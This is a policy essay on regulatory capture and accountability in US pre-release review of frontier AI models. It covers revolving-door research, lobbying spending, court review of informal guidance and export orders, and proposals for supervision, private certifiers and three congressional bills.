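Sheila Bair, who led the FDIC during the 2008 crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tested the fear behind such proposals, using career histories of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators from a professional networking website. Discussing the study, the economist Cochrane (2014) noted that about 10% of the people in it moved between regulators and the industry each year.

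Lucca and colleagues found that more officials left for the industry, and more people joined the regulators, when enforcement was intense. They concluded that this fit "regulatory schooling", in which officials acquire knowledge that banks will pay for, since tough enforcement makes that knowledge more valuable. It did not fit a "quid pro quo", in which officials trade leniency for jobs, because more of them should then leave when enforcement is weak.

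If this explanation is right, officials still have a reason to favour complicated requirements, since simple ones would make their knowledge worth less. They could have the same reason to leave expectations unwritten. If only ten people know how a review really works, an official among them would lose some market value by publishing a clear guide to it.

The study looks at overall flows, so it can't show whether a particular official did a favour for a future employer. Agarwal and colleagues add some evidence on leniency, since states whose examiners more often found jobs in finance were tougher on banks. But they also use that job-finding rate as a measure of examiners' skill. Skilled examiners could be tougher on average even if the hope of a job softened some of them, and the two effects would partly cancel out.

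Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* warns that restricting such moves could also make good people harder to recruit. Of the people who became regulators in 1988, 88% were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008, and the most educated tended to leave soonest. A government AI testing centre would face the same problem, since the people best able to test a frontier model can also get jobs building one.

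### Favourable treatment without capture

Carpenter has long argued that a regulator can favour established companies without acting on their behalf. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models an agency that gradually learns about a product and has to decide when it knows enough to approve it. Political pressure affects how long the agency can wait, so a drug for a well-organized group of patients may get a faster decision even if its maker never lobbies.

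In later work on the FDA, Carpenter made the agency's reputation central to the explanation. Approving a dangerous drug can damage that reputation for decades, so officials want to be confident in a drug before they approve it, and they become confident sooner when they know the company.

A hypothetical example shows how large this advantage can be. An AI agency approves a model once it is at least 95% sure the model is safe. From past experience, the agency is 90% sure before testing that an established developer's model is safe, but only 50% sure about a newcomer's. A safe model is twice as likely as an unsafe one to pass each test, so each pass doubles the odds that the model is safe.

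| | Odds before testing | Passes needed | Confidence reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | 9 to 1 | 2 | 97% |
| Newcomer | 1 to 1 | 5 | 97% |

If each test takes a week, the newcomer waits three weeks longer even if its model is just as safe. Officials have done nothing improper, but the result looks like favouritism. It would become favouritism if they kept assuming the established developer's models were safe despite evidence to the contrary.

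Fear of embarrassment can also make officials lenient. The economist Clare Leaver studied the commissioners who regulate US utilities' prices. In states that shortened commissioners' terms, the share of utilities facing a formal price review fell from about 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990, according to Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture*. In states that kept long terms, it fell from 57% to 25%. Leaver argues that officials who will soon need a new job avoid decisions that might lead a company to complain in public and expose their mistakes. The difference between the two groups is only weakly significant, and commissioners with short terms may simply have needed time to learn the work. If Leaver is right, companies whose complaints would attract attention may get gentler treatment than those whose complaints would be ignored.

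Results after approval could help distinguish between these explanations. If large developers' approved models caused more serious incidents than small developers' models with similar abilities and numbers of users, officials would probably have held the large developers to a lower standard. Frontier AI reviews are too few and too secret for anyone to make that comparison yet.

### Early evidence from AI

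Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts in January and February 2024, before the United States had a pre-release review that the industry could capture. They did not invite anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured US AI policy, but many worried about how much influence it had.

Agenda-setting, such as steering officials toward some risks and away from others, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13 and companies' control over information in nine. One expert said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. In seven interviews, experts worried that the status of technology executives can make officials more receptive to their views. None of them said that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry.

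The experts disagreed about how much the movement of staff mattered. Two independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. Others expected the problem to grow once governments had rules to enforce, because companies would compete to hire the people who had written them. There are still no good data on such moves in AI, so nobody can repeat the banking study for the officials who test models.

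POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had also given more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections.

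These sums measure effort more than success, and POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. The election money goes towards choosing legislators, so it is more relevant to published law than to private reviews. Spending figures are also little guide to what happens in a review, where a developer's engineers may influence testers just by answering their questions.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of 27 mechanisms. They state that the study does not measure how far capture has gone, so it is more useful as a catalogue of tactics than as evidence that they worked. Their list is also broader than Wei and colleagues' definition because it includes companies' violations and contested readings of privacy and copyright law, which don't require any influence over officials.

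### Do private criteria favour large developers?

The groups that asked the White House to publish its framework argued that secrecy would entrench the biggest companies. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) gives the reasoning: a company that knows what a review involves can build for it, while others have to guess. Three large developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, had already signed agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre in May 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). Staff at these companies could learn how government testers work before a newcomer had met any.

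But large developers have advantages under published rules too. Developers Alliance (2025), an industry group, objected that Colorado's AI law would burden small companies by requiring annual impact assessments. A current or former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that competitors have to pay for them as well.

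| Advantage | Comes from | Would publishing the criteria remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the criteria first | Access | Yes |
| Knowing how reviewers interpret them | Access | Partly, if officials also publish their reasons |
| A good record with the agency | Experience | No |
| Lawyers, lobbyists and secure facilities | Size | No |
| Surviving a three-month delay | Size | No, but a fixed deadline would help |

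Suppose a review costs every developer $3 million, and a company without access to officials spends another $1 million working out what they want. A start-up without access and with annual revenue of $20 million would spend 20% of its revenue. If the government published the criteria, that would fall to 15%, while a developer with access and revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.015% either way. These figures are invented, but whenever the fixed cost of a review is much larger than the cost of guessing, publishing the criteria will help small companies without putting them on equal terms with large ones. Giving small companies lighter duties addresses the difference in size more directly. California's SB 53 requires a safety framework only from frontier developers above its revenue threshold, though smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports and report critical safety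 incidents. But a small company with a dangerous model would get the lighter duties too.

Large developers have not behaved as if private criteria helped them. OpenAI objected to making such reviews the default, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry longed for a return to Biden-style regulation. The summer's interventions delayed Anthropic and OpenAI, not start-ups, and officials treated the two companies differently. But a policy can hurt large companies and still hurt their smaller competitors more, so these complaints don't settle whether private criteria favor large developers.

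In 2024, only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues touched on companies using AI policy against competitors. One economist thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. That is still a fair point about start-ups that can't afford to train a frontier model, but it applies less to a company whose first frontier model is nearly ready, and even less as training becomes more efficient.

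For those companies, the access advantage is real, but nobody has measured it. The government could remove much of it cheaply by giving every developer the same briefing, even if it kept the test questions secret. It would then be easier to see how much of the remaining gap came from company size.

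## Court review and ways to make informal decisions accountable

A developer that thinks officials have treated it unfairly can go to court. US judges have tests for whether guidance works as a binding rule and whether official pressure amounts to a threat. Both could apply to officials' private request to hold back a model, but developers would find either test hard to meet. Congress has also removed most ordinary court review of export controls.

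### When guidance counts as a rule

In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), power companies and industry groups challenged an EPA document on the monitoring that state officials should require in air pollution permits. They sued in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies. The document ended with a statement that it was only guidance, but the court looked at how the EPA used it and set it aside because the agency had skipped notice and comment. The court held that guidance is binding in practice if the agency treats it as controlling, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies to believe their permits will be invalid unless they comply.

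The same court's decision in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014) weakens the case that Parrillo's carmakers and drug companies might seem to have under this test. The dispute was over guidance on permits for coal mines. The court accepted that companies may conform because "the writing is on the wall" about what a permit will require, but held that they could not sue over the guidance because it had no legal consequences of its own. They had to wait until the agency refused a permit.

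OpenAI would have had an even weaker case against the request to limit GPT-5.6, because the request had no legal consequences. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions, a company can usually challenge only a final decision with legal consequences.

The August framework is a more likely target for a lawsuit. If officials refused to let a company release a model until the company accepted terms found only in the framework, the company could argue that the framework binds it in practice. The government could answer that the APA exempts military and foreign affairs functions from notice and comment. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." The company would therefore also have to prove what the framework requires, but the White House did not let companies copy it.

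### When pressure becomes coercion

After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, met executives from the insurance market Lloyd's. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she offered to be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it in order to punish or suppress someone's speech.

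Courts consider the official's words and tone, their power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. OpenAI could have made a fair argument on these points. The two White House offices did not regulate OpenAI directly, but the Commerce Department had just restricted a competitor's models, and a source said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval.

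Showing that the request suppressed speech would be harder. Officials objected to what GPT-5.6 could do, not to views expressed by the model or OpenAI. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, but they have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech.

*Vullo* is more useful to a company that officials punish for its public statements. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that in August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation for its public criticism, not because of a credible threat. But in September, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. In October, Anthropic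 asked the court to reconsider. Because the courts are divided, a developer cannot count on a retaliation claim succeeding once officials cite national security.

### Why export controls mostly escape review

Commerce's June order to Anthropic clearly had legal consequences, which a request may not, but Anthropic could not have won under the APA by showing that Commerce had weak evidence or gave no reasons. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the parts of the APA that require notice and comment and let courts overturn arbitrary decisions.

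The exemption lets officials act quickly and protect intelligence, but it leaves companies to argue either that an order violates the Constitution or that the department acted entirely outside its powers. Both arguments are difficult to win. In 2025, the Supreme Court compared the second to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

The exemption would not have protected the request to OpenAI, because the White House offices did not make that request under the export statute. But a court would have had no binding decision to overturn. Officials who can choose between an export order and a request can therefore avoid most court review either way.

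### A suit that ended early and one still open

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 over the order to Anthropic. Legion's developers included Canadians working in Canada, who could no longer use Fable 5. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to cancel the order.

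Legion argued that no statute gave Commerce this power. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes two of Legion's arguments. One was that the law on economic emergencies excludes "informational materials". The other was based on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. These arguments were less far-fetched than they might have been a year earlier, because the Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February.

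Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case before a judge ruled on it. Legion's law firm said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that companies still needed clear and enforceable rules. Courts can sometimes decide a case after the dispute has ended if the government might repeat its conduct, and Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But Legion had its service back and little reason to keep paying for litigation.

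Protect Democracy's suit seeks documents, so lifting a restriction would not end it. The group requested the August framework and related records on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. It asked the court to order the agencies to release the records or justify withholding them by September 30, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

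On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list it provided:

| Records withheld | Length | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity statute, privileged government communications |
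| Draft executive order, May 24 | 7 pages | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI developers, June 25 to September 17 | 46 pages | National security, the same statute, confidential business information |

The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. The government's use of it is hard to reconcile with what an official implied in August, that the framework was unclassified, or with the decision to show the framework to a group of companies. Part of the text might reveal classified benchmarks, but the government said it could not separate out anything for release.

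The government's claim of privilege can also be challenged. One privilege it cited protects advice from before a decision, and courts do not normally let agencies use it to hide the final policy they apply. Another protects the president's communications and can cover final documents too, so the government may win even if its other arguments fail. No court had ruled on the exemptions by early November.

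The refusal still showed that the 28 messages identified trusted partners whom the government, using developers' confidential customer lists, had cleared for early access to a covered model. This supports Altman's account that officials approved access "customer by customer", although the White House had insisted that it granted no permission.

### Why developers seldom sue

The NRA waited six years for its Supreme Court ruling, and an appeals court then gave Vullo immunity from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after its limited preview began. A judge can temporarily block an order long before a case ends, but often too late to affect a model release.

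A developer deciding whether to sue also has to consider how officials will treat its next models. Suppose each day of delay costs it $5 million, and a lawsuit has a 40% chance of cutting ten days from a review. The expected benefit of suing is $20 million. If there is also a 25% chance that angry officials will add five days to each of the next four reviews, the expected cost is $25 million before legal fees. These figures are invented, but a small risk to future releases can outweigh a good chance of winning the current case. Even if the developer wins, the court may only send the decision back to the same officials, who can reach the same result with better reasons.

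Anthropic did not join Legion's suit. When a reporter asked about it, Anthropic pointed to a statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. Yet it was already suing over the Pentagon's label, which threatened lasting damage and followed failed talks. Judges therefore see an unusual selection of cases, brought by customers, advocacy groups and companies already in open conflict with officials. A lawyer advising a developer about an ordinary request still has to rely on cases about power plants and gun insurance.

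### Remedies inside the agency

Since courts can do so little, agencies would have to make most improvements themselves, or Congress would have to require them. Publishing redacted decisions is one of the least expensive improvements. The Internal Revenue Service has published its private tax rulings without taxpayers' names since Congress required it in 1976. Other taxpayers cannot rely on the rulings as precedent, but they can see how the agency reasons.

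Redaction would work less well for frontier AI because people in the industry could identify a model from its abilities and the date. An agency could wait six months or summarize several decisions together, but either would make the information less useful. Developers might also tell testers less if they expected their answers to be published. The agency could limit this loss by publishing its own reasoning and withholding the developer's evidence.

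Publication helps only if officials write down their reasons. Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic gave none, and even one paragraph on the weakness that worried him could have helped the company fix it. Writing reasons takes time, but in an emergency officials could issue an order at once and explain it within a few days. A bigger problem is that officials write cautiously when they expect a judge or journalist to read their reasons. They may put a safe reason in writing and discuss the real one by phone.

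If a restriction has an expiry date, officials must act to keep it, so they can't leave a company waiting as the FDIC did when it asked banks to pause their crypto plans. But a short-staffed agency could miss the date and let a dangerous model return, and a developer could exploit this by answering questions slowly. Renewal can also become routine, as with the national emergency over Iran, which US presidents have renewed every year since 1979. An agency should have to produce new evidence for each renewal, and the countdown to expiry should pause while a developer withholds information.

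Officials can also turn repeated decisions into rules. In August 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China, and in October the bureau published a rule for the whole industry. Congress could require officials to draft a rule after, say, the third similar decision about AI models. Officials might avoid this by describing every case as different, and a rule based on three cases could preserve early mistakes. It is safer to set deadlines and contact points this way than test scores.

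Independent appeals could correct mistakes faster than courts. A 1994 law requires banking agencies to offer them, but banks rarely appeal, largely because they fear annoying their examiners. An appeal in a 30-day AI review would have to take about a week. The people hearing it would need security clearances and could not report to Cairncross or Kratsios, whose offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Companies would appeal only refusals, so testers who dislike being overruled may become lenient unless someone also reviews a sample of approvals.

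Rotating officials regularly makes it harder for them to grow too close to a company. US nuclear inspectors who work full time at one plant normally have to move after seven years. But a new reviewer has to learn how a developer's systems work, and that takes a lot of staff time for an agency with few experts. The agency could keep the main reviewer and rotate a second person who checks the conclusions. Comparing the two reviewers' judgments would also show whether the first had become unusually strict or lenient, much as alternating examinations revealed differences in strictness between state and federal bank regulators.

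### The case for supervising developers

These remedies mostly limit officials' discretion. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that officials should have more discretion and much more information. Companies could not do certain things, such as train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accepted supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview staff and watch how developers used unreleased models.

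At first, supervisors might do little more than spread good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Wills thinks this approach suits AI because its most serious risks are still speculative. The government could learn about them without writing rigid rules too soon, and developers would have a reason to be open if it earned them lighter treatment.

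Wills acknowledges that supervisors could act arbitrarily, identify too closely with companies or block useful products. Companies may not know how to comply, officials may gradually extend their authority, and hackers may target the secrets that supervisors hold. As safeguards, Wills proposes clearly limiting supervision to the most capable developers and the most serious risks, hiring staff with enough technical skill, and maintaining strong information security. These measures would make supervision more competent, but companies would still need written reasons and appeals to contest arbitrary demands.

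In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the article behind that post, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can work, the goal matters more than the risks of official discretion, and supervision can achieve the goal. Governments have barely tried the alternatives, so it is hard to show that none would work. Banking offers some evidence that supervision can achieve its goal, since banks that got more attention from supervisors were safer on average. But Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had wide powers and used them too slowly.

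A more intensive version, dedicated continuous supervision, would give each developer its own permanent team of officials. The team would receive regular data, meet the developer's staff often and investigate surprises, for instance by repeating a safety test whose result looked too good. This would help most with models used inside a company, where a danger could appear months before any release. Unlike inspectors at nuclear plants, the officials would not have to work in the developer's offices full time.

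The staffing is manageable only because there are few frontier developers. In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The same staffing for five AI developers would take 75 to 100 people. Rasser reports that the government's AI testing centre had about 30 staff in July 2026. Constant contact would also increase the risk of capture, so this version needs rotation and a second reviewer more than ordinary supervision does.

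### Private certifiers or a public agency

Dean Ball would move much of this work outside government. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that government authorize several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. The bodies would oversee whole companies because developers update their models almost every week.

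Several certifiers could try different methods, and one bad certifier would not control the whole industry. But developers might choose the most lenient one, as Countrywide seems to have done with its bank regulator. Ball includes safeguards against this, but their effectiveness depends largely on whether the government would withdraw a lenient certifier's authority. Another drawback of the lawsuit protection is that courts would hear fewer cases about what reasonable care requires. Certification alone would also not stop Commerce from sending a developer an export order.

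Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, prefers a government agency with powers written for AI. It would review models for up to 30 days before release. If a credible and urgent threat appeared later, it would have 72 hours for an emergency review before imposing a temporary remedy, and 30 days to issue a written decision based on independent checks. The government would have the burden of proof, companies could go to court, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. The remedy would depend on the danger:

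| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A fix and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people misusing the model | Conditional or narrower access, with more logging |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions and required changes |
| An acute national security threat | An emergency order and classified review |

This process might not have been faster in June. If the 30 days had begun after a 72-hour review, the written decision on Fable 5 could have come as late as July 15, two weeks after Commerce lifted the controls. In the meantime, the restriction would have been milder, perhaps a fix and monitoring instead of a worldwide shutdown. But officials would first have had to agree that the jailbreak was narrow, and Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about that. Developers could not predict which of Rasser's remedies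 they would face without something like Anthropic's proposed severity scale.

Rasser expects critics to say that companies would capture the agency, and answers that the June shutdown was already a case of capture because it began with a competitor's private report. That goes too far, since the competitor, Amazon, also invests in Anthropic, and its report may have been right. Rasser's safeguards are sensible either way: fixed and staggered terms for leaders, limits on moving to industry jobs, several competing evaluators, public funding instead of industry fees, and an end date that forces Congress to reconsider the agency. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped testing centre would cost about $84 million a year, compared with roughly $30 million in total since 2024.

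Congress could combine Wills's and Rasser's approaches by giving supervisors wide powers to investigate and holding them to Rasser's deadlines whenever they restrict a model. Supervisors need freedom to decide what to ask because nobody can list every danger in advance, but they have much less need to issue orders without an explanation or an end date.

### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI but had enacted none of them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would leave to officials rather than write down.

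| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main duty on developers | Transparency and outside evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before releasing an advanced model | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
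| Main decision left to officials | Whether to block a dangerous model | Whether to approve each release | What the standards require, and whether to block a model or limit how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act requires the least. The version introduced in July based developers' duties on their size and included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor, has since revised it, but Jay Obernolte, the original sponsor, has not formally joined the new version, as Hashim and colleagues note. Without binding safety standards, developers would know what to disclose but could still be unsure what would lead officials to block a model. California's SB 53 leaves a similar gap, but it gives officials no power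 to stop a release.

The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal approvals into a formal licence. This would increase officials' leverage, since Parrillo found that companies follow guidance most closely when they need permission to sell. But refusing a licence is normally a final decision that a company can challenge in court, unlike an informal request. Developers would therefore have a better chance of contesting officials' decisions, provided Congress did not exempt licensing decisions from court review as it did export controls.

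The SAFE AI Act would impose the most demanding written duties and give regulators the widest discretion. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, announced an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Regulators could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limit the growth of a model's capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. "Meaningful" is an open norm in Kaplow's sense, and developers would learn what it requires from the evaluators in their offices unless the regulator published its interpretation.

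The draft's timetable makes this worse. The commerce secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency orders, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Until then, the secretary could probably halt a model before the government had written the standards meant to explain such decisions. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring, from the first day, that emergency orders include written reasons and an expiry date.

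In early December, the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, although Congress had not yet voted on the July bill that proposed independent audits.
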